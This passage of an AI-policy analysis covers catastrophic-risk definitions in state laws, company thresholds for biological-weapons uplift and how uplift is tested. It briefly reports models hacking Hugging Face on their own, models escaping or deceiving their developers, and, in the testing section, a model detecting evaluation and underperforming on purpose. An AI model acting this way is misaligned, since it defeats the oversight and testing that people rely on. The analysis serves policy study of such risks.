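Regulators could publish the rule but keep the test questions secret, as they can in confidential federal testing. Companies and the public would still know which kinds of help count, what result fails, and what happens next, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the test is any good. The FDA, by contrast, lets people observe part of its decision-making at advisory committee meetings. A regulator could show the questions to a few vetted outsiders, though everyone else would have to trust them.

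Keeping too much secret is also a danger. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information online about how to make a bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor recount this in a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime by giving instructions. A rule on AI tests could be just as narrow, keeping secret the test items that would help an attacker but not the pass mark.

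The third premise is stronger for capabilities than for outcomes. Evaluators can test whether a model gives certain kinds of dangerous help, but they can't show before release that nobody will use the model in an attack. A standard that required this would be impossible to meet.

### The objection that defences belong downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection, that the model is the wrong thing to test. They argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on its context, which a model often doesn't have.

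Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal tricks an employee into giving away a password. The criminal might use AI to scan social media, pick a target and write a persuasive email. Each task is ordinary. A model asked to write the email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the plan exists only in the criminal's own software. The developer can keep the criminal from getting the email by making the model refuse such requests, but honest users would then lose a useful tool.

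They conclude that the main defences should be downstream of the model, at the points where an attacker has to act. Against phishing, these defences include email filters, browser warnings and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would concentrate on the stages where an attacker has to obtain materials, including through better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Ball largely agrees. He worked on DNA screening policy in the Trump administration and thinks AI makes such policies more urgent.

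The 2026 essay also argues that restricting what AI companies can release is unfair, because it puts the burden on toolmakers rather than on the people who commit the crimes, and cuts off everyone else who would have used the tools well. The restrictions may also gain little time, since the authors estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

Some of the context problem is specific to their example. Millions of people write persuasive emails at work, but very few need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Restricting that help to vetted users, as Esvelt suggested, would not make the model much worse for everyone else. The regulator would have far fewer honest users to accommodate, though context would still matter because the same knowledge can help a vaccine researcher.

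Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that governments have done little to build downstream defences, which they blame on the difficulty of getting many agencies and companies to act together. As long as orders for dangerous materials can still go undetected, a safeguard on the model is worth more than it would be in a country with strong defences.

The AI Futures Project has a different reply, about AI systems that are themselves the attackers. It accepts that controls outside the model are useful while AI is roughly as capable as people. But it thinks filters would work against a much more capable system about as well as a good password works against a determined intelligence agency. It also thinks developers will have to ask whether their models are loyal, much as an agency worried about spies has to ask about its own staff. This reply depends on AI advancing far beyond human ability, which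 Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. It is more relevant to an AI system that overthrows a government than to a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help.

The objection is also weaker against testing than against blocking release. Hospitals, laboratories and security teams can learn from a test what is coming, even if the model goes on sale the next day. Narayanan and Kapoor rank voluntary evaluations before release as a relatively mild measure, and say that good ones could give defenders more time to prepare. They object much more strongly to licences and bans on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of their criticism would apply to a standard that kept a model off the market indefinitely, but not to one that required tests and disclosure.

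Their argument does little to weaken the case for child-safety tests. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, wrote that it does not extend to laws on the harms AI causes now. A chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm seems to be one of these harms. The model also usually has the relevant context, because the teenager has been telling it how they feel. So someone could consistently support testing whether companion apps encourage self-harm and oppose blocking models for containing knowledge of biology.

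### The forecast and Executive Order 14365

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which President Trump signed in December, aims to replace a patchwork of state AI laws with a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. He ordered two of his advisers to draft a legislative recommendation that would override conflicting state laws, but they may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. The order also exempts most rules on data centres and states' own use of AI, plus other topics the administration may choose, but the exemptions don't name biological weapons or other catastrophic risks.

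The child safety exemption applies only to the recommendation to Congress. Trump also told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list can lose some federal broadband money. None of these provisions exempts child safety. Futurism described the order as a threat to numerous state rules that protect children, but the law firm Taft notes in *Executive Order 14365* that the order does not overturn any state law by itself.

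Even so, the order is evidence against the idea that one kind of test leads almost inevitably to the next. A politician who wants few rules for AI companies can make an exception for children and keep opposing other rules. The exception may make this easier, because it removes the most popular reason for regulating. Some of the order's supporters would divide the rules differently. The America First Policy Institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework* recommended treating child safety and transparency as protections, separate from what it called ideological mandates. That could allow laws that require developers to disclose catastrophic risks, though not necessarily laws that block a release.

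The order is still limited evidence about legislators, since a president wrote it and Congress doesn't have to follow his recommendation. It also concerns whether states or the federal government should make the rules, so a national standard could include tests for biological weapons even if it overrode every state law on the subject.

The 1962 drug law is the best precedent for Tegmark's forecast. Congress responded to a scandal about birth defects by adding a requirement that had little to do with them. But Kefauver had already held his hearings, and the FDA was already reviewing drugs before sale, so Congress only had to give it more to check. A scandal about a children's chatbot would not give legislators the same opportunity, because no federal agency yet approves AI models before release.

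## When a harm counts as mass-casualty

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on AI catastrophes. All three count a harm as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses similar figures. Anyone adding catastrophes to a children's safety standard would also have to set a minimum size, and could use the wording legislators have already accepted in these laws.

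### One definition in three states

The approach comes from SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Ball opposed. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning a short list of disasters, most of which had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

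Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and convened experts to advise on them. The result was SB 53, which he signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

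New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and legislators then restored some stronger measures through negotiation, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

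AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words, so one column of the table covers all three.

| Condition | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (enacted) | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | "Mass casualties", with no number |
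| Property damage | More than $1 billion | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes |
| Causal test | The developer's work on the model, or its use or release, will "materially contribute" to the harm | The model "caused or materially enabled" the harm |
| Single incident | Required | Not required; a series of cyberattacks could count together |
| Listed causes | The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user | Use or creation of the same kinds of weapon; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including those for which the model gave precise instructions; serious crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity |
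| Exclusions | Information already public in a similar form; lawful activity of the federal government; harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute; falls in the value of shares | Information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere; harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute; harm that did not come from the developer's own actions |

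All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition matters most to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and summarise the results for each new model, but don't have to achieve any particular result. The definition determines what a developer must examine, whereas under SB 1047 it would have helped determine what a developer could release.

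### What each condition does

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Legislators halved the threshold while SB 53 was going through the legislature, which made the bill broader. In July 2025 it was more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators. By September it was more than 50. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, but the list includes no reason for lowering the threshold.

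The $1 billion figure covers damage to property, including intangible property, but not losses in the value of shares. Without that exclusion, a bad product launch could count as a catastrophe, because a company's shares can lose billions of dollars in value in a day.

"Materially contribute" is a fairly loose causal test. The model has to make a real difference but doesn't have to be the main cause. A much stricter test would make little sense for weapons, since the main cause of a terrorist attack is the terrorist. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier version of the RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Even a dangerous model probably won't lead to a massacre, so that test could have excluded most of the risks worth assessing.

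The single-incident condition separates disasters from harms that add up across many users. Suppose a model has 500 million users and contributes to one death for every five million of them. Without the condition, those 100 deaths would be double the casualty figure, even if none of them were connected. The July draft also counted harm from one "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators removed those words, and the final law does not define an incident.

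The statute requires a risk to meet the casualty or damage threshold and also to have a cause on its list, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary presents these as alternatives. Help with a nuclear weapon is a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to enough casualties or damage, and a billion-dollar loss does not count if its cause is not on the list. The listed causes largely follow the advice of Newsom's expert group, which had singled out AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

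A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. The July draft covered any model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, which would have made developers account for every criminal who might use a coding assistant. That is a much larger job than assessing what a model might do by itself.

Under the exclusion for public information, developers aren't responsible for a model that merely repeats a chemistry textbook. The information must be available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), so a developer can't excuse dangerous information by pointing out that a rival's chatbot also provides it. The exclusion for lawful federal activity mostly concerns the armed forces and intelligence agencies, whose work can involve killing people or breaking into computers.

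### Five cases

The definition describes a risk, so an event meets it if a developer who foresaw the event would have to treat it as catastrophic. The same wording also applies after the event. If a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, the developer must report it to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Each case below is assumed to involve a frontier model.

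In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands (*Artificial intelligence*, The Irish Times). Suppose a similar group made its nerve agent with expert-level help from a model and caused the same casualties. Thirteen deaths are far below the threshold, so at least 38 survivors would have to count as seriously injured. With thousands hurt, that seems likely. But the statute doesn't define serious injury, so a court would have to decide whether it includes someone who recovered after a night in hospital.

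A court would also have to treat the releases on three subway lines as one incident. It probably would, because one group planned them for the same morning. The July draft's reference to a "scheme" would have settled the question. Whatever the final casualty count in Tokyo, a developer assessing risk in advance could hardly leave out such an attack, because a group that can make a nerve agent might kill many more people the next time.

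**A pathogen release that kills 500 people** is the clearest case under the definition. The deaths might be spread over several months and many cities, but they would all result from one release. The developer's best defence would be that the model only gave the attackers information they could have found elsewhere in a similar form. This would be harder to argue if the model had corrected their mistakes or combined scattered findings into advice for their situation. The laws would not apply if the attackers had used a specialised biology model that took less computation to train, even if just as many people died.

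If 200 people died by suicide after separate conversations with one chatbot, the definition would exclude all of the deaths, even though the total is four times the casualty threshold and the model may well have contributed to every one. Each conversation is most naturally a separate incident with one victim. A lawyer could argue that the single incident was a faulty update that made the chatbot dangerous, but the incident must also involve the model doing one of the listed things, and encouraging suicide is not on the list. Murder is, but California treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime.

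The single-incident condition therefore excludes most child-safety harm from these laws, however many children are affected. Chatbots harm children in separate conversations, or over months with the same child, so those harms never form one large incident. Other laws cover some of this harm, since SB 1119's duties can apply to harm to a single child. To combine the two kinds of standard, legislators would have to add self-harm to SB 53's list of causes, drop the single-incident condition for that harm, and probably drop the casualty figure too.

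**A power cut that costs $2 billion** may or may not count, depending on who caused it and what the money was lost on. The list of causes includes an attack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but not one directed by human hackers who used the model to write their code, however much damage they did. SB 1047 could have covered the hackers' attack if the model had given them precise instructions. If a model running part of the grid shut it down by mistake, that would also fall outside the definition, unless the model had escaped its operator's control.

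The $2 billion might not all count either. Burnt-out transformers and spoiled food are damaged property, but much of the cost of a power cut is lost sales, and it's unclear whether those are a loss of property. If they aren't, and they make up more than half of the total, the power cut falls below the threshold. It could still qualify if more than 50 people died or were seriously injured because heating or medical equipment failed.

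Suppose a group uses a model to take control of a government unlawfully, without killing anyone or destroying property. The definition excludes this event because it involves no casualties and no billion-dollar loss, even if the model does something on the list, such as extorting officials with no human oversight.

If the group had killed 60 guards by directing a model to make a chemical weapon, the definition would cover the deaths, but it would treat the coup no differently from an attack on a shopping centre. Citizens who lose their constitutional government can no longer vote out their rulers or challenge them in an independent court, and a count of deaths and dollars leaves out that loss. SB 1047 might have covered a coup under its clause for other grave harms to "public safety and security". Even then, someone would have had to show that a bloodless coup was comparable in severity to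 mass casualties or $500 million in damage. SB 53 has no clause for other grave harms.

Lowering the casualty threshold from 50 to five would still exclude a coup in which nobody dies. A standard that covers threats to government stability, meaning the unlawful overthrow, disabling or capture of a government, would therefore need a separate definition that doesn't depend on casualties.

### Whether to use numbers

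Supporters of numerical thresholds can argue that they make the rules clearer. A developer can be fined for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and employees who report such a risk have legal protection against retaliation. Developers and employees therefore need some idea of what the term includes. A rule against "serious societal harm" would leave them unsure what it covered, and officials could interpret it too broadly.

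*Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary governor who wants to shut down the chatbot Grok over some posts he calls a threat to democracy. His attorney general replies that the bill covers only catastrophic harm and that the posts don't qualify. The version of SB 1047 that legislators passed also covered other grave harms, so it gave the governor slightly more discretion than the post suggests, while SB 53 gives him less. But the limits that stop him from inventing a threat to democracy also exclude a real coup, and legislators can't easily fix one problem without making the other worse.

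Numerical thresholds also keep a law's reach narrow. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from a campaign site, said the bill addressed "only" extreme risks, to reassure people who feared a general AI regulator. Ball's worry that the list of harms will keep growing has less force when each harm has to pass a high threshold. This probably helps to explain why the approach spread. Anthropic supported SB 53, although some industry groups still opposed it. Two other states then adopted its definition, so a company can now assess the same kind of risk for all three states.

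These figures are arbitrary, as all thresholds are, including speed limits. Nothing important changes between the fiftieth victim and the fifty-first, and California moved from 100 people to 50 within two months. The choice of figure matters little for a pathogen that could kill a million people, because a developer would have to assess the risk under either one, but it matters more for events such as the Tokyo attack, where whether the harm counts as mass-casualty could depend on how doctors classify a few dozen injuries.

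The single-incident condition also means that ten unconnected attacks that kill 40 people each, 400 in total, do not count as a catastrophe, while one attack that kills 51 does. A regulator who wanted to prevent as many deaths as possible would not choose this rule, but legislators may have good reasons to treat large events differently, since a single disaster can overwhelm hospitals when scattered deaths would not.

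The laws are also much more exact about severity than about probability. A risk has to be "foreseeable and material", but the laws give no figure for how likely it must be. Two developers could agree that an attack has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year and still disagree about whether the risk is material. The laws also don't define a serious injury, a single incident or a cyberattack, so developers know that the line is at 50 people but not exactly which harms count towards it.

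High thresholds can also hide warning signs. The Irish Times reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face on their own. That resembles one of the listed causes, but without mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, it would not count as an actual catastrophe. SB 53's incident reports help little here because most cover only events that cause actual harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk. Developers that learn of smaller attacks should still consider them when assessing what their next models could do.

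The most serious difficulty for a pre-release standard is that testers can't predict casualties from the help a model gives. Whether an attack kills 13 people or 500 depends on the attackers' skill, the place they choose and how quickly hospitals respond.

The state laws deal with this by requiring large developers to define their own capability thresholds for identifying models that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer might decide that any model able to guide a novice through the hardest stages of making a weapon meets the threshold. Evaluators can test for that without predicting a death toll. The 50-person figure then mainly excludes minor dangers, and most of the dispute is over what counts as expert-level assistance. The European Union's definition of systemic risk has no casualty figure, so its regulators depend even more on such judgements.

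## What biological weapons uplift means

A model provides uplift towards a biological weapon if someone gets further with it than they would with the best other tools available. A model can therefore contain a great deal of dangerous information and provide no uplift, for example if a novice fails just as often with it as with a textbook and a search engine.

Uplift can be measured by subtracting the chance of success without the model from the chance with it, or by dividing the chance with the model by the chance without it. The two methods can give very different impressions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 0.01% to 0.1%, and an expert's from 10% to 15%. The novice becomes ten times as likely to succeed and the expert 1.5 times as likely, but the expert's chance rises by 5 percentage points and the novice's by only 0.09.

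### Who gets what kind of help

Claims about uplift are easy to misread if they leave out who is getting help, at which stage, towards what goal, and compared with what. For example, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI rated its o1-preview model a medium risk because the model could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. That finding is much narrower than "the model helps people make bioweapons", but it still leaves out what the help is compared with.

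The person the model helps could be a novice, a trained scientist or a member of a state weapons team. A novice might need someone to explain every step and spot mistakes. A scientist already has the basic skills but may need advice outside their own specialty, while a state team has plenty of experts and would mainly gain speed or new designs. There are far more novices than experts, so the number of novices the model helps also matters. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticizes OpenAI's threshold for novices because it could mean enabling 0.01% of them or 100%. In a country with a million novices, that could be 100 people or all one million.

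A biological attack has four broad stages: planning, acquiring materials, making the agent and releasing it. An attacker has to get through all of them, so the overall chance of success is the chances of passing each stage multiplied together. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of planning well, then a 50% chance of acquiring what the plan requires, a 5% chance of making the agent and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively. The overall chance is 1%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise this only to 1.25%, while one that raised the chance of making the agent from 5% to 10% would raise it to 2%. A model that scores well on planning questions may therefore add little risk if attackers usually fail at another stage.

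A model can also be much better at helping with known biological agents than with new ones, because it can explain the published literature on a known agent, whereas a new one requires ideas that nobody has written down. In OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, quoted at length in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), two pandemic experts judged that the model struggled to come up with novel threats. OpenAI still rated the model High for biological and chemical capabilities, a level that concerns help with known threats.

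Microsoft's policy, also quoted in METR's comparison, rates risk by both the user's skill and whether the weapon is known or novel. The risk is medium if the model gives an expert some help with a known weapon. It is high if the model gives meaningful help with a novel weapon to an expert, or with a known weapon to someone with a general science education. It is critical if the model greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person, or helps an expert develop something new and highly dangerous.

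### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw the line

Most leading developers set their own thresholds for biological capabilities. The table shows those in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Give meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
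| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, with suitable equipment, complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | Significantly help them create or obtain weapons and deploy them |
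| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Not stated | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons, for example through novel designs or much faster processes |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A baseline without generative AI | Provide uplift that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its two CBRN levels with CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

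OpenAI's thresholds may change too. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In November it was still using the High and Critical levels to judge GPT-6.2 (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

The thresholds sound alike, but a single model could cross one company's line and not another's:

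- **A model that helps novices make a known agent but not release it** would meet OpenAI's High threshold, which only mentions creating the threat. It would not have met Anthropic's CBRN-3, which also required help with deployment.
- **A model that helps a trained scientist on a small budget but is too technical for novices** could meet Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns resources, but not OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns skill.
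- **A model that runs a laboratory by itself and makes a known, regulated agent** would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It would probably not meet Anthropic's CB-2, because the agent isn't novel.
- **A model that helps a state team make a known agent much faster** could have met CBRN-4, but it would not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold unless it could also do the work without people.

The companies' thresholds can also differ on the scale of harm. Google DeepMind's threshold requires severe harm, but the sentence that defines OpenAI's High level sets no minimum number of victims. If a model helped a novice make a poison that could kill five people, OpenAI could read that sentence literally and rate the model High, or it could exclude the case because its framework as a whole concerns severe harm.

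None of these words has an agreed measurement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' documents against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because the documents used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The grades cover only what companies have written, and a company could be more careful in practice. But outsiders can't check a decision against a threshold without knowing what the threshold means.

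Developers also sometimes apply the safeguards for a threshold without concluding that the model has crossed it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it makes a company's announcement that it is treating a model as High weaker evidence of the model's capabilities than it sounds. A public standard would have to specify whether a model fails only when evaluators show that it gives uplift, or also when they can't rule it out.

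### The tools of 2021

OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Those tools include search engines and scientific papers but not modern chatbots. Comparing each model with the tools available on the day of its release would often give a different answer.

Suppose a novice with the tools of 2021 has a 1% chance of making a weapon, four successive models raise this to 1.4%, 2%, 2.8% and 4%, and a model crosses the threshold if it at least doubles the novice's chance. The second model and all later ones cross it if evaluators use the 2021 baseline, but none does if they compare each model with the one before, because each improves the novice's chance by only about 40%. All four models would then pass, even though the novice is four times as likely to succeed with the last one as with the tools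 of 2021. These figures are invented, but the problem would arise with any series of small improvements.

There is a good argument for updating the baseline over time. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, blocking a new one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. A comparison with 2021 can't show a regulator deciding whether to block a release what that release would change.

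But under a moving baseline, after the first developer failed for releasing a dangerous model, every developer that followed with a similar one would pass. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. A moving baseline should at least exclude help that attackers can't get. If a rival's model can produce instructions for making a weapon but its safeguards reliably block them, that model shouldn't be used to justify releasing one without such safeguards.

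Google DeepMind's baseline leaves out generative AI, much like SB 53's exclusion for public information, but it doesn't fix a year, which could become an advantage over time. If better laboratory equipment makes biology easier for everyone, a novice in 2030 will do better than one in 2021 even without a chatbot, and a comparison with 2021 could make the whole improvement look like the model's effect.

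A standard could use both kinds of baseline for different decisions. A fixed baseline without AI would determine whether a model needs safeguards, so that the requirement could not weaken with each new release. If the safeguards proved inadequate, the regulator could compare the model with what attackers can get today before deciding whether to block it.

### From uplift to expected deaths

Uplift measures how much a model helps an attacker, but a regulator also needs to know how much harm that help is likely to cause. A simple model is:

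expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per success

As an example with invented figures, suppose there are two attempts a year, each has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 2 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 2,000 deaths a year. If an AI model doubles the chance of success to 2%, the toll rises to 4,000, so the model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year.

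No single year would match this average, because a successful attack would kill 100,000 people and most years would have none. With two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, about 98% of years would pass without a successful attack. Over a decade, the chance of at least one success would be about 18%, or 33% with the AI model. Ten years without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence that the model was safe.

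AI could also change the other two inputs. A capable assistant might lead people to try attacks they would otherwise have thought hopeless, and it could help attackers choose a deadlier agent. If the number of attempts and the chance of success both doubled, the expected toll would be 8,000.

The calculation works better when done separately for each kind of attacker. In the earlier example, the novice's chance of success rose from 0.01% to 0.1% and the expert's from 10% to 15%. If novices made ten attempts a year, each with an agent that would kill 10,000 people, and experts made one attempt a decade with an agent that would kill a million, the model's help would add 90 expected deaths a year from novices and 5,000 from experts. If the novices could make an agent as deadly as the experts' one, their figure would be 9,000 instead. A threshold written only for novices, like OpenAI's High level,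 could miss the larger danger in the first case, where it comes from experts, but not in the second.

Researchers can learn something about two of the three inputs. They can run trials to estimate how much a model improves someone's performance at laboratory tasks, although a person who succeeds at those tasks could still fail to carry out an attack. The number of deaths per successful attack varies enormously between agents, but epidemiologists have data on past outbreaks and models of how diseases spread.

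The number of attempts is the least known input. Attempts are rare, the people behind them hide them, and nobody can run an experiment to measure how many more a new model would lead to. If there were one attempt every 50 years instead of two a year, the toll in the original example would be 20 deaths a year instead of 2,000. The model would double the toll in either case. So evaluators can learn roughly how much a model multiplies the danger without knowing how large the danger was to begin with, but a regulator needs to know both to weigh the model's harms against its benefits.

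### What the Oxford convening concluded

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss how developers should make such estimates. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) presents their conclusions. A risk tier is a category of expected harm, such as "acceptable" or "dangerous", for which a developer commits to responses in advance.

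The memo recommends using numbers wherever possible, because nuclear engineers and aviation regulators do, and because numbers show how much a safeguard reduces the risk. For AI risks whose error bars are too large for this to be useful, it recommends that developers use a set of representative scenarios. The highest tier would be the full scenario occurring, and lower tiers would be parts of it. If scenarios are also impractical, developers should return to thresholds based only on what the model can do.

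Caputo and colleagues thought that cyberattacks were well suited to numerical estimates. Attacks happen often, victims report many of them, and small ones are likely to come before large ones, so forecasters have a record to learn from. Biological attacks have almost none of these advantages, so scenarios seem a better method for them. For example, the top tier might be a novice completing every stage for a known agent with the model's help, and a lower tier might be a novice completing only the planning with that help.

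The memo also argues that testing a model's capabilities isn't enough, because the risk depends on who might use it and whether they can get past its safeguards. It suggests that governments are better placed than AI companies to survey malicious groups. Such surveys would help estimate the number of attempts, which no developer can measure alone, although intelligence agencies can miss attempts too. The estimate would also need updating after release, for example when a skilled new group appears.

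Finally, the memo recommends safety buffers, which are margins for measurement error. If the threshold is a 2% chance of success for novices and evaluators could be wrong by half a percentage point, a developer should act at 1.5%. The buffer should be larger when measurements are poor and when the harm would be worse. Both are true of biological weapons, so a standard that followed this advice would require safeguards well before anyone had proved a model dangerous.

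### Laboratory accidents

All of these definitions assume that someone wants to cause harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that this approach focuses too much on deliberate misuse and too little on accidents. Accidents have long caused harm in both legitimate laboratories and illegal weapons programmes, and AI could make them more common by enabling more people to attempt more ambitious experiments.

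GovAI is particularly concerned about what it calls "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who work with dangerous materials at the edges of the normal safety rules. Most of them mean no harm, but if a model helps a hobbyist grow a pathogen in a garage, the neighbours could still fall ill.

The expected-deaths model can also cover accidents if experiments replace attempts and the chance of an accidental outbreak replaces the chance of success. Suppose, again with invented figures, that scientists run 10,000 risky experiments a year, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an outbreak, and that each outbreak kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If AI doubles the number of experiments, the expected toll rises to 200, even if no laboratory becomes more careless. The people who benefit most from the AI may here be honest scientists, and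 some of the extra experiments will lead to new medicines.

There is good reason not to count all help with risky biology as uplift towards a weapon, since a model could then fail a test simply because it was useful to a competent vaccine laboratory. GovAI does not propose counting all such help. It describes biosafety as the foundation of a layered defence, not as a replacement for measures aimed specifically at catastrophic misuse. Accidents are more frequent than deliberate attacks but usually do less damage.

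Most of its proposals concern laboratories and access to AI models. It would require biosafety certification from anyone who wants to use models with high-risk biological capabilities, and create a register of accidents and near misses involving AI. It would also set containment standards for automated laboratories, including rules for when an experiment must stop for review. The certification requirement would fit easily into a pre-release safety standard that restricts dangerous capabilities to vetted users, because the vetting could check users' safety training as well as their intentions.

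Tests for weapons uplift cover some of the accident risk. If a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, it can also guide a careless novice who has no interest in weapons. But these tests would miss a model that encourages hobbyists to attempt experiments they can't contain. Evaluators could test for this behaviour by describing an unsafe experiment and recording whether the model warns them or helps them continue.

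## How biological weapons uplift is tested

Evaluators can't measure uplift directly, because that would mean asking people to make a biological weapon. Instead, they test performance on safer tasks and estimate uplift from the results. In the cheapest tests, a model answers questions. In the most realistic ones, beginners work with a harmless virus in a laboratory for weeks, with or without a model's help. Models have done much better at answering questions than at improving beginners' laboratory work, so a developer's conclusion depends heavily on which kind of test it trusts.

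### Question sets

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, says that 172 of the 279 questions include an image. The developer used only the 107 questions without images, so its score isn't comparable with scores on the full test.

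Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 56% on the version with images, compared with an average of 22.1% for human experts. Three slightly older Claude models scored between 47% and 57%. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners.

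A high score shows that a model can answer hard practical questions written by an expert. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer, and even a perfect answer doesn't give them the manual skill to follow it. A low score is more informative, since a model that can't answer such questions probably can't help much in a laboratory. But this only holds if the test measured the model's full ability. A model may refuse some questions, or detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

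The VCT has also become less useful for deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average, and all four of these models score more than twice that. The company can no longer use the test to tell which of them would meaningfully help a novice.

Anthropic also uses two longer tasks, in which the model must design a complex virology process from start to finish. A score above 0.80 counts as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other, on which an earlier model had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skip small steps the graders give marks for, not to lower capability. If that's right, a regulator using 0.80 as the cutoff would have reached a different result on the second task because of a change in writing style.

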